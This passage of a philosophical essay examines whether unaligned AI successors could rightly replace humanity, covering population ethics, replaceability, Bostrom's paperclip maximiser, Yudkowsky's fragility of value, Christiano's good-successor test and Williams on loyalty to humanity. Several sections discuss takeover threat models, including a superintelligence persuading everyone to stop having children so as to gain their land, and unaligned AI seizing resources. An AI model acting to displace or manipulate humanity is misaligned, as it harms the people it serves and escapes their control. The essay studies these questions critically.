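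Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, takes a position between the first two groups. He argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. People can still reasonably want others to come after them, think about them and value their work, and this wish can be part of a good life. But stronger considerations can outweigh it, for example if those later people would suffer badly. Shiller cites Lenman to show that an earlier end would not be bad in itself. But if another thousand generations of humans would add nothing from an impersonal point of view, Shiller needs to explain why a thousand generations of machines would add something. His best answer is that somebody will live on the Earth in either case, and it is better if they live well. This limits the argument to a choice between two populations, so it gives no reason to populate an empty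 planet.

David Benatar, the best-known member of the third group, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. Roberts (2025) explains in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that an antinatalist of this kind thinks people ought to choose extinction even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

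Benatar accepts *dying-extinction*, in which people have no children and live out their lives, but not *killing-extinction*, in which people die before their time. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines his two reasons for thinking death bad: it deprives people of the good things in life, and it annihilates them. Benatar can therefore say that it was a misfortune for someone to be born and would be a further misfortune for her to be killed.

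In B, humans die out in the way Benatar recommends, but they also create 100 billion new conscious beings, ten times the number of humans in A. If those beings ever suffer, he has to regard the creation of each one as a harm. He could be indifferent to their creation only if their lives contained nothing bad, because he thinks a life of mild pleasure without any pain is neither a harm nor a benefit.

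Mogensen uses this last claim against Benatar. He compares a life with welfare 1 in each of two periods to a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. By Benatar's own account, the first life is no worse than never existing. The second life seems better than the first, because the extra happiness outweighs the small amount of pain. If it is better, then it is also no worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to say that it is never worth accepting any pain for the sake of greater pleasure, which would rule out even going to the dentist in order to enjoy a holiday more.

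Shiller doesn't fit easily into any of the three groups, because Torres sorts people by their view of a world without humans, and Shiller cares mainly about who would live there instead. He has no objection to humanity unless something better could use its resources.

### Killing one person to create another

If welfare is all that matters, it is unclear why humans should dwindle slowly. A person with 50 units of welfare ahead of her uses housing and food that could support a successor with 80. Killing her painlessly and creating the successor would raise the total by 30. On the total view, C is better than A for the same reason, even after subtracting everything the killing destroys.

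Philosophers call this the problem of *replaceability*, from Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979). Singer argued that it can be permissible to kill an animal painlessly if it has no awareness of itself and another animal with an equally good life takes its place. He made an exception for persons because they want to go on living, and he thought it wrong to frustrate that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this desire makes little difference. He argued that if new lives can make up for lost pleasure, then new people who also want to live, and whose desires are satisfied, can make up for frustrated desires.

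Singer's answer was that creating a desire and then satisfying it gains nothing. Having plenty of water in the house is no reason to make yourself thirsty. On this "debit view", a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. McMahan finds this unconvincing. It fits thirst, but people also have desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as the desire to write a novel or see their children grow up, and it is good for them to acquire and fulfil these. If satisfying a desire only cancelled a debt, measuring welfare by desires would imply that no life could be better than neutral and that nobody should have children.

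Singer tried to avoid this problem by adding that pleasure and friendship have a value that doesn't depend on desire. But if that value can outweigh a frustrated desire, enough happy new people could outweigh one person's desire to stay alive. If it can't, it is wrong to have children, since every child will have some desires that are never satisfied.

McMahan's own explanation of why killing is wrong begins with the strength of a person's interest in her future. Her plans, memories and character connect her to the person she will be next year, while a newborn baby has very few such connections. He thinks there is much more reason not to take a benefit away from someone with a strong interest in it than to produce the same benefit by creating someone new. This rules out replacing one person with another in nearly every case.

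Giving extra weight to the losses of existing people, by multiplying them by some number w, doesn't rule out C. The killing takes at most 500 billion units from the humans, and the successors gain 8,000 billion, so the losses outweigh the gains only if w is greater than 16. If there were ten times as many successors, w would have to be greater than 160. Whatever weight one chooses, enough happy successors would outweigh the losses. McMahan recognises this problem and says it is one reason he rejects every form of utilitarianism.

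### Rights and consent

He instead accepts a *constraint* on killing. A constraint is a limit on what people may do to someone, even if doing it would produce a better result. Most people believe, for example, that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. In C the successors kill 10 billion people and 100 billion come into existence, which is one killing for every ten new lives. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five who already exist and want to live, it is hard to see how it could be right to kill one to create ten who don't yet exist and would never know if they weren't created.

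McMahan doesn't think any constraint is absolute, and he grants that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. Even if a choice about the whole future of the Earth is as extreme as conditions can get, increasing the scale doesn't change the ratio, and each person killed has the same complaint as the surgeon's victim. A defender of C has to say that killing becomes easier to justify when someone does it ten billion times.

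So the killing in C can be wrong because it violates rights, whatever the sum of welfare, but it doesn't follow that it would be good if the successors' lives stopped. Several countries exist because settlers massacred the people who lived there before. We can call those massacres crimes without wishing that the present inhabitants, who took no part in them, would disappear.

Shiller relies on consent to keep his proposal away from C, but it would be very hard for humanity to die out by consent. Every group in every generation would have to choose to stop having children. If 10,000 people in one valley refused and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 10 billion people again in about 1,400 years. To prevent this, somebody would have to stop the dissenters from having children or take away the land they needed, and the future would no longer be the one Shiller defends. If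 people kept to his limits, the likely result would be a smaller human population living alongside the machines. He could accept that, since he is willing to keep a few human communities, but the next generation could still dispute the machines' claim to the remaining resources.

Consent can also justify less than it seems to. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everybody in the world that it is wrong to have children, so humanity dies out in about 120 years. If the arguments were good and people were free to reject them, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. But a machine that could convince 8 billion people of anything could convince them of this whether or not it was true, and it might stand to gain their land. Courts can set aside a will when the person who inherits the house talked the owner into changing it, even without proof that he lied.

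## Thought experiments about successors whose future would be worthless

Future B scores well in the calculations because its description guarantees that the successors are conscious and enjoy their lives, but nobody choosing a real successor would have that guarantee. Several well-known thought experiments describe successors who are brilliant and powerful but whose future seems worthless, or nearly so. Each future lacks something different, so the thought experiments don't all support the same conclusion about what a good successor would need.

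### A society with nobody to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious or has any welfare. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". It is a richer version of Future D. Bostrom keeps the wealth, technology and intelligence and removes only experience. The example relies on the intuition that wealth and technology are good because somebody benefits from them.

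Bostrom worried that economic competition could produce such a society without anyone intending it. If an unconscious program does a company's accounts more cheaply than a conscious one, the company has a reason to use it, even if its managers value consciousness highly. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander adds that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. But he allows that consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case any machine able to outcompete humans would be at least as conscious as they are.

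People who imagine Bostrom's society tend to imagine themselves walking around in it, which adds a conscious observer that the society is supposed to lack. The philosopher Alexandre Erler avoids this in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) by asking what people would want for themselves. He imagines an offer of many extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking. The sleepwalker could acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel, but she would never be aware of doing so, and no one would ever read the novel. Erler thinks few people would accept. He also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, which keep making advances in science and culture that no conscious being notices. He doubts that such a world would contain much value.

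Someone who thinks that knowledge and beauty are good in themselves can disagree and say that Future D is at least better than bare rock. But a library on a dead planet also contains science and literature, so she would have to explain what an unconscious system adds by producing more of them.

### The paperclip maximiser

"Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom was warning that a very intelligent machine could have a foolish goal. The example has become the standard picture of a worthless future, but it is a poor test of what makes a future worthless, because several things go wrong at once. The machine kills everybody, in most versions it feels nothing, and it uses the galaxy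 for something trivial.

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, changes one of these features by imagining a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from each new paperclip. Humans enjoy pursuing odd goals too, and Barnett doesn't think that a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is much worthier in itself than a machine's desire for a paperclip. In a similar case from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man clever enough to earn his living by solving mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for this man.

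Suppose that happy paperclip makers settle an empty galaxy and harm nobody. Many people who dread the original machine would probably mind this future much less, which suggests they were reacting mainly to the killing and the lack of conscious experience. Others would still think it a terrible waste to fill a galaxy with contented beings who only do one thing.

### Losing a single value

Yudkowsky defended a strong version of that complaint in "Value is Fragile" (2009). He argued that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherited human morals in detail, and that losing just one of several human values could ruin it. If future minds never got bored, they might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might live in machines that simulated success and friendship. If they didn't care about consciousness,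 they might build Bostrom's society.

An intelligent mind has to explore to learn, but exploring is useful only up to a point, so even an intelligent mind could settle into repetition. A woman who eats at the same restaurant every evening should try many dishes at first. If she cares only about taste and never tires of anything, she should then order the best one for the rest of her life. A mind that explored in this way might do excellent science for a thousand years and then stop.

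In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future, but that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. This makes his view less demanding than it first appears, because a species could have all three without having music or romantic love.

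The endlessly repeated experience may also be better than it looks. Every repetition feels as fresh to its inhabitants as the first, so they have no complaint. A human who imagines their lives gets bored, and may mistake that boredom for a defect in the lives. Yudkowsky could answer that people want the future to contain variety and discovery whether or not its inhabitants would miss them. That is a reason to think the repetition falls far short of what was possible, but not that it is as worthless as paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), says that he is no fan of experience machines either, but that it would still be worth giving up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of paperclips.

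Yudkowsky thinks that small errors can be as bad as missing values. He expects that if an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness were altered at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen for this is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Sweetness was a fair guide to nourishment when our ancestors chose between wild fruits, but confectioners can search through far more possible foods for the sweetest, and they arrive at boiled sugar. Similarly, a machine with nearly correct values might choose well in familiar situations but badly when it could rearrange a galaxy.

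Whether the machine would choose badly depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose that it gives every possible future a score, M = T + e, where T is the future's true value, e is an independent error, and both are zero on average. If T and e follow bell curves with the same spread, the average true value of futures with score M is M/2. However hard the machine searches, about half of the winning score is true value, and the future it picks is very good. But suppose that enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values. The highest scores will then nearly always come from enormous errors, and the average true value of futures with such scores falls back towards zero, the average for a future picked at random. Nobody knows which case is more like a superintelligence. Carlsmith says that the argument needs a much better account of when and why the two kinds of value diverge.

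### Carlsmith's challenge

If small differences in values can make a future worthless, other humans should alarm us too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience forever, or with bliss in a machine cut off from reality. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be little better than paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard.

People who agree about nearly everything today might also want very different futures. Carlsmith borrows an example from Alexander: utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if they took their principles to extremes, the utilitarian might want to cover the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might want everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that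 share a track through San Francisco and Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region.

Carlsmith extends this reasoning to differences between humans. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each regard the other's perfect universe as nearly worthless. Even one person's values can change a little when she reads a book or falls in love. Someone who took fragility fully seriously could trust nobody with the future except herself, as she is at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and doesn't think Yudkowsky does either, but he thinks Yudkowsky's premises lead to it unless something else rules it out.

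Yudkowsky expects most humans to agree after reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's account of machines, in which the world corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, so reflection could take the mind in countless directions. Humans, like these machines, have to sort out conflicting drives, and Carlsmith asks what makes their reflection any more reliable. Humans do start closer to one another, but nobody has shown how close they must start to reach agreement.

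Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that values are so fragile in practice. She points out that one could equally call faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learns its values from human writing might likewise get everything roughly right instead of omitting boredom altogether. But the face programs produce typical faces, and one that searched for the face with the highest possible beauty score might well produce something grotesque. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about AIs that behave in familiar ways than about one that pushes a single goal to its limit.

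Carlsmith responds that the thought experiment is frightening mainly because one agent gets control of everything. Humans have never had identical values, and they live together partly because rivals, courts and voters prevent anyone from imposing their own. He wouldn't want most humans to rule the galaxies unchecked either, though he thinks a great many of them would produce something far better than paperclips. But dividing power is not enough, because a universe shared between staple makers and thumbtack makers is hardly an improvement, and humans with nothing to offer either side might not survive in it. Those who care about good things would also need enough strength to protect those things.

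A commenter on Carlsmith's essay questioned whether powerful beings with different values must make things worse for us. Population growth also adds people with different values and shrinks each existing person's share of power, but the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter conceded that AIs would be different if they were warlike or formed an alliance against humans.

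Anyone who judges successors by human values has to decide how much difference in values to accept. Humans differ from each other, so if even small differences are unacceptable, "human values" isn't one standard, and Musk has almost as much to fear from Page as from a machine. If she accepts the differences between humans, some machines might be acceptable too. She could say that the acceptable range includes nearly all humans and no likely machine. That may be true, but the more machines learn from human writing, the harder it will be to explain why the boundary falls there.

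### What would make a successor's future valuable

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be acceptable successors to humanity. An *aligned* AI, in his sense, tries to do what people want, so that they can go on deciding what future they want. He calls an unaligned AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to provide more than 90 per cent of the value that an aligned AI would. Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by building it, but he said that more thought might move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

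Christiano asks separately which AIs deserve our concern and which should run the universe. A toddler's happiness matters a great deal, for example, but that doesn't qualify her to run a hospital. He fears that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, especially once companies can design machines to seem sympathetic. People who think of AIs as humanity's children imagine them filling space with their own strange art, but Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling space in pursuit of some equivalent of profit.

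In Christiano's deliberately odd example of a good successor, people simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own, then hand that civilisation the real world. Its members wouldn't share every human value, but they would have come about in much the same way as humans did. Christiano doubts that their moral worth would depend on details such as whether their planet was 10 per cent smaller. Before the handover, he would test whether they were kind, and in particular whether they would do the same for another civilisation rather than risk extinction. If every kind civilisation followed this plan, they would in effect all swap homes, and none would have to gamble on an AI that it didn't know how to align.

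Christiano admits that the plan sounds insane and would be a hopeless way to build AI. But it gives a reason to believe that a future could be good even if nobody had copied human values into the beings who ran it. He wants the test because evolution also produced humans who commit massacres. The people giving the test would have to rely on their own idea of kindness.

Alexander's conditions are closer to what humans might recognise as a civilisation. He would like successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to care about art, science, philosophy and other things for their own sake. Some of this would follow from almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics. Music might not, because in humans it seems to be a by-product of how their brains work, and ruthlessly selecting machines for one task could eliminate it. He is also unsure whether millions of copies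 of one AI would form a nation or a single hive mind. Requiring individuality is harder to justify than requiring consciousness. One enormous mind that loved mathematics and was happy for a billion years would have no friends, but its life would not obviously be worth less than the lives of many smaller minds.

Alexander also does not think that humans could guarantee these qualities by merging with the machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can rewire a whole brain to combine it with an AI, the human part will likewise only hold the machine back.

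Faggella requires consciousness and open-ended self-creation, by which he means that the successor should keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. The first requirement rules out Bostrom's society, which might invent new things forever with nobody to experience them, and the second rules out conscious minds that repeat one blissful moment. But successors could meet both requirements and still be miserable, and they might even keep discovering new kinds of pain. Faggella presumably wouldn't welcome that future, so he needs to add that their lives go well, or that they treat one another decently.

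All these lists were written by humans and mention things humans like, so one could object that they only restate human values. On this view, an unaligned successor is good exactly when it turns out to be aligned in the respects that matter. The lists do have human origins, but an impartial judge could still apply Alexander's conditions to octopuses or aliens without asking how closely they resembled us. The lists also differ in how much of their content would still hold if humans were wrong about the good life. Christiano's assumes the least about what such a life involves, because he would trust a process like the one that produced humans, while Alexander's mention of art assumes more.

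### Would unaligned AIs do about as well as humans?

Barnett argues that, on the total view, human control of the future is better than control by unaligned AIs only if it produces more welfare. He sees no strong reason to expect that it would.

He first considers whether the machines would be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose independently in both, it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. The octopus is weaker evidence about machines than about animals, because octopuses and humans both have nerve cells and had to keep a body alive. If there is reason to doubt that machines are conscious, the doubt applies to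 aligned machines as much as to unaligned ones, since developers would train both in similar ways.

Barnett then questions whether humans would use their power to create happy beings. Few humans are total utilitarians. They mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to eat them, and they tend to protect wild habitats even if the land could support data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects that humans with aligned AIs would mainly spend their new wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs would have learned moral concepts from human writing, and he thinks they could easily care about welfare as much as humans do, or more. He concludes that aligning AI may be roughly neutral on the total utilitarian view. He still supports it for the sake of people alive now, and thinks extinction would be bad mainly because they would all die.

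Ryan, a commenter on his essay who works on AI safety and admits that this may bias him, replied that most value will come from those who deliberately try to create it. If 10 per cent of people want to fill the universe with good lives and 90 per cent want status, the status seekers might bid up the price of beautiful land on Earth and leave most of the galaxy's computing power for the idealists to buy cheaply. A small minority of human altruists could then determine most of what happens. Ryan also warned that two minds trying to create good experiences might disagree about which experiences are good, so that one mind's best efforts would achieve a hundredth of the value or less by the other's standard.

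Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether a being creates it for itself or for others, so selfish AIs could also produce a great deal of it. Ryan responded that selfish beings have little reason to create many more beings, so they would waste most of the universe's capacity for happiness. This seems right, but it applies to selfish humans as much as to selfish machines. The dispute therefore depends on how many altruists there would be among humans and among AIs, and what those altruists would want after thinking for a very long time.

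Another commenter, Rohin, gave a simple model with a million possible values, of which humans hold 1,000, including his own. An aligned AI that weighted every human value equally would give his a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI would hold S values picked at random from the million. The chance that his is among them is S/1,000,000, and it would then get a weight of 1/S, so its expected weight is (S/1,000,000) × (1/S), or 1/1,000,000. Whatever S is, the expected weight of Rohin's value is a thousand times higher under the aligned AI.

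Barnett asked why this reasoning wouldn't also condemn the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows. Five hundred years ago, hardly anybody was a utilitarian. Rohin replied that he expects future humans' values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares more background with them. The thousandfold advantage depends on treating the machine's values as a random draw, which is implausible for a machine trained on human writing. It also depends on counting the wish to create happy lives as one of a million equally likely values, while Barnett thinks this wish is simple enough for many kinds of mind to arrive at. But Rohin is right that a utilitarian has some reason to prefer the humans if she knows that some of them agree with her and doesn't know what the machines will value.

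### Artificial heirs as insurance

The comparison changes if humanity is going to disappear anyway. In their 2024 article "Human Extinction and AI", Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed preparing artificial heirs in case runaway climate change or a very lethal pandemic wiped humans out. Unlike Faggella, they regard human extinction as a tragedy. The alternative to their heirs would be an empty planet rather than Future A, so even the barely happy successors of Future E might be worth creating.

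Two philosophers, Erler and Walter Glannon, published commentaries on the proposal. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler raises the concern that the effort would be better spent preventing extinction. But he agrees that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, since nobody can be sure that prevention will succeed.

The insurance works less well if AI itself kills humanity, because a hostile superintelligence might also want the heirs' computers. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs could fight back if it were ready in time. Erler points out that friendly machines strong enough to protect the heirs could presumably protect humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might itself be an acceptable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely, because the standard examples involve an unconscious tool that pursues its instructions perversely,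 such as by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

Lavazza and Vilaça seem willing to accept heirs who have no experiences. Erler considers a defence of this view based on personal survival. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions connects her to her later self. If beliefs and memories are just states defined by their function in a system, an unconscious machine could have them, and a person could survive as that machine even after the human species is gone. If knowledge and achievement are good for someone even when she feels nothing, surviving this way could also be good for her.

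Erler doubts several of these assumptions, and he uses his sleepwalker example to argue that people wouldn't want such a life even if all of them were true. He would therefore revise the proposal to argue for conscious heirs. If living people could become those heirs, extinction might even be benign, because the species would end but its members would go on. If they couldn't, conscious heirs who had inherited humanity's better qualities would still be worth having. Heirs without experiences would be useless as insurance against extinction, because no one would be left to benefit.

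### How sure must we be that the successors are conscious?

Nobody can currently tell whether a machine is conscious, so a person choosing between A and B might use probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that B's successors are conscious and have welfare 80 each, and suppose they are otherwise worth nothing. B's expected total is then 8,000*p* billion units, and A's total is 500 billion. The two are equal when *p* = 500/8,000, which is 6.25 per cent.

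The successors might also be conscious and suffer. Let *q* be the probability that each of them has welfare −80. B's expected total is then 8,000*p* − 8,000*q*, so B beats A only if *p* − *q* is more than 6.25 per cent.

| Chance that the successors are happy | Chance that they suffer | Expected total for B, in billions | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 400 | A |
| 7% | 0% | 560 | B |
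| 50% | 45% | 400 | A |
| 50% | 40% | 800 | B |

In the second row, humanity makes way for successors who have a 93 per cent chance of feeling nothing. In the last row, it does so despite a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 billion beings in misery. Most people would find these choices reckless. A defender of the method can reply that the threshold is low only because B, if it works out, is sixteen times as good as A, and that a small chance of a large enough gain is worth taking.

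But this reply makes the verdict depend on how many successors someone imagines. With a thousand times as many, the threshold falls to 0.00625 per cent, or one chance in 16,000. Anyone could justify replacing humanity with any machine by imagining enough copies of it, provided she couldn't completely rule out that the copies would be happy. Because this method can justify almost any gamble, it gives little support to B.

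The ranking reverses if the chance of machine consciousness is 7 per cent instead of 5, a difference too small for any researcher to measure. The choice of theory about what makes one population better than another matters even more. On the average view, if a future in which nobody feels anything counts as zero, B's expected value is 80*p* against 50 for A, and the threshold for preferring B rises to 62.5 per cent.

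Multiplying by probabilities can also give the same total to prospects with very different risks. Suppose it were certain that 6.25 billion of the successors were conscious, each with welfare 80, and that the rest were not. The expected total would be 500 billion, the same as with a one in sixteen chance that all 100 billion are conscious. But in the first case some successors are certain to be conscious, while in the second there is a fifteen in sixteen chance that the universe contains no conscious beings. Someone who understands the arithmetic may still care about this difference because she thinks it is wrong to stake everything on a single bet that nobody can repeat.

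Even a person who is willing to bet should ask whether she has to do so now. Christiano prefers an aligned AI to a promising successor partly because it keeps options open. Suppose people carried on as in A until they found out whether the successors would be happy, and made way only if they would. The expected total would then be 8,000*p* + 500(1 − *p*) billion. With *p* at 10 per cent and no chance of suffering, that is 1,250 billion, compared with 800 billion for choosing B at once. Waiting also removes the risk of creating beings who suffer. This assumes that little would be lost by waiting and that a reliable test for consciousness is possible. An interview wouldn't be enough, since a machine trained on human writing could describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it had ever felt anything.

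## Thought experiments about loyalty to humanity

Suppose the successors passed a reliable test for consciousness, and were happy and kinder to one another than humans are. Many people would still want humanity to continue, and no calculation would change their minds, because they prefer their own kind. Philosophers disagree about whether this preference is more like a mother's loyalty to her children or more like racism.

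### Williams's aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in 2006, three years after his death. In it, he imagines that aliens arrive on Earth. If they come to kill everyone, as in the film *Independence Day*, he thinks the ethical question is easy, because people will defend themselves without first debating anybody's rights. Other aliens would raise harder questions. Some might be benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live close to humans. Others might be reasonable, fairly good-looking, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes conflict, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

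Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who would accept the plan on principle, and resisters, who would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he considers an ethical idea people already have. People seldom need to state it, because no other animal on Earth can argue with them or appeal to a loyalty of its own.

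Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens, who know human history well, might conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He doesn't claim that they would conclude this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he thinks that collaborators who hesitated couldn't be sure they weren't showing the prejudice they condemn. He writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

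Williams doesn't say how the aliens would remove humanity. If they killed everyone, as in Future C, a collaborator could change sides without feeling any loyalty to her species. She could say that people have a right not to be killed, and she would say the same if humans were killing aliens. The case tests loyalty only if the removal wrongs nobody, for instance if the aliens use honest arguments to persuade people to stop having children. That would be Future B, with the aliens as the successors.

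### The argument that there is no cosmic point of view

Asking people which side they are on would settle little if loyalty to humans were simply a mistake. Most of the lecture argues that it isn't one. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Whatever is important is important from some point of view, and the universe doesn't have one.
2. So humans have no importance to the universe, either high or low.
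3. People who put humans first don't have to believe that humans matter more to the universe. They need only mean that humans matter more to *them*, which is hardly surprising.
4. Critics want to give priority to some other property, such as self-awareness or rationality. If they say that it matters because people value it, then it has the same standing as being human, which people also value. If they say that it is simply better for the world to contain this property, they are bringing back the idea of cosmic importance.
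5. So there is no point of view outside human life from which anyone could show that loyalty to humans is a mistake.

The second step exposes the common mistake of finding human smallness humiliating, as if humans had failed a test of cosmic significance. If Williams is right, there is no such test. He suspects Bertrand Russell of this mistake, because Russell wrote mournfully about how tiny and short-lived humans are in a pitiless universe. Anyone who argues that humans are too insignificant to be worth preserving makes the same mistake.

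The fourth step is weaker. In teaching notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger objects that valuing humans because they are human only restates the preference, whereas valuing creatures for their complex cultures gives a reason that can also be applied to other animals. Hettinger adds that critics of this preference don't need a cosmic viewpoint any more than Williams does, since they are also human and can start from the belief that suffering is bad.

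If Hettinger is right, the dispute takes place within human values, and Williams has defended loyalty only against people who claim to speak for the universe. Moral realists would also reject Williams's first step. Sidgwick could write about the point of view of the universe without supposing that the universe cares about anything.

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu made a similar reply in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009). Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that for Savulescu the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it whether or not they care, and that this involves nothing supernatural. Grau, who defends Williams, answers that Savulescu has merely asserted what Williams argued against for years. Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what already motivates her could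 lead her to do it. Grau also points out that even if reasons of Savulescu's kind exist, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. This seems right, and it means the argument over cosmic importance can't decide between Futures A and B.

Williams also asks readers to imagine a literal impartial observer, who feels all the suffering in the world as vividly as her own. She would be in unbearable torment, and he thinks anyone who acted on such knowledge would annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer both reply that this observer leaves out the world's pleasures. If she felt those too, she would have reason to spare the planet unless the suffering outweighed the happiness. Grau doubts the pleasures would console her. He compares her to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required the torture of one child. But the torment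 shows only how much a human mind can bear. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain couldn't operate, but that wouldn't make any patient's pain matter less.

### Singer's parallel with racism

Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that it is wrong to discount a being's interests because of its species, just as it is wrong to discount them because of race. Williams replied that people justify the two attitudes differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on the bare statement that somebody was black, and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help at once, without needing a theory about what makes humans special.

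Savulescu answers that this difference is an accident of history. Racists could have given no reason beyond "because he's white", and people who favour humans could have relied on bad theories, such as the claim that humans have souls. Grau responds that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that loyalty to humans isn't a prejudice. But in that case the difference doesn't help the loyal human much, because a racist who gave up his false theories and said he simply preferred white people would be more honest but still a racist.

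Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. He imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to them. Grau concludes instead that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense of the word, which is older than the science of biology and doesn't depend on anyone's genes.

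This answers the charge that loyal humans care about chromosomes, but leaves it less clear who counts as human. If the silicon neighbours count because they lived alongside everyone else, going to school, falling in love and burying their parents, then machines that did the same might count too. Loyalty would still not extend to newly built successors that had never shared anything with humans.

### Kagan's doubts and Singer's response

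The philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer never showed this. Singer relies on the principle that people should give equal consideration to like interests. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about the word "like".

The principle that like interests count equally depends on what makes two interests alike. If they are alike when they make an equal difference to the welfare of the beings who have them, the principle conflicts with some common beliefs. For example, many people think that an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than the equal misery of a prisoner who committed a horrible crime. If two interests are alike only when they are alike in every way that matters morally, the principle is hard to deny, but a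 speciesist can accept it and say that species is one of the things that matter.

Singer chose the first meaning and replied that equal consideration still allows people to punish criminals, chiefly because punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan was asking whether a guilty person's suffering counts for less, not whether to punish him. But he agrees with Singer that speciesism is wrong and offers another argument against it. He calls skin colour and species *merely biological* properties because they entail nothing about a being's mind, and argues that such properties should not affect how much its interests count. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that a successor is made of silicon, unless silicon turns out to prevent consciousness.

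Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he argued that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. Kagan thinks people give priority to *persons*, meaning rational, self-aware beings. His own version, *modal personism*, also includes beings who could have been persons, such as a human born with severe brain damage. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer answers that Kagan has misconstrued his argument. He adds that supporters of natural law ethics have long given extra weight to members of species whose typical adults are persons, and that Kagan seems unaware of how much this view has already been criticized.

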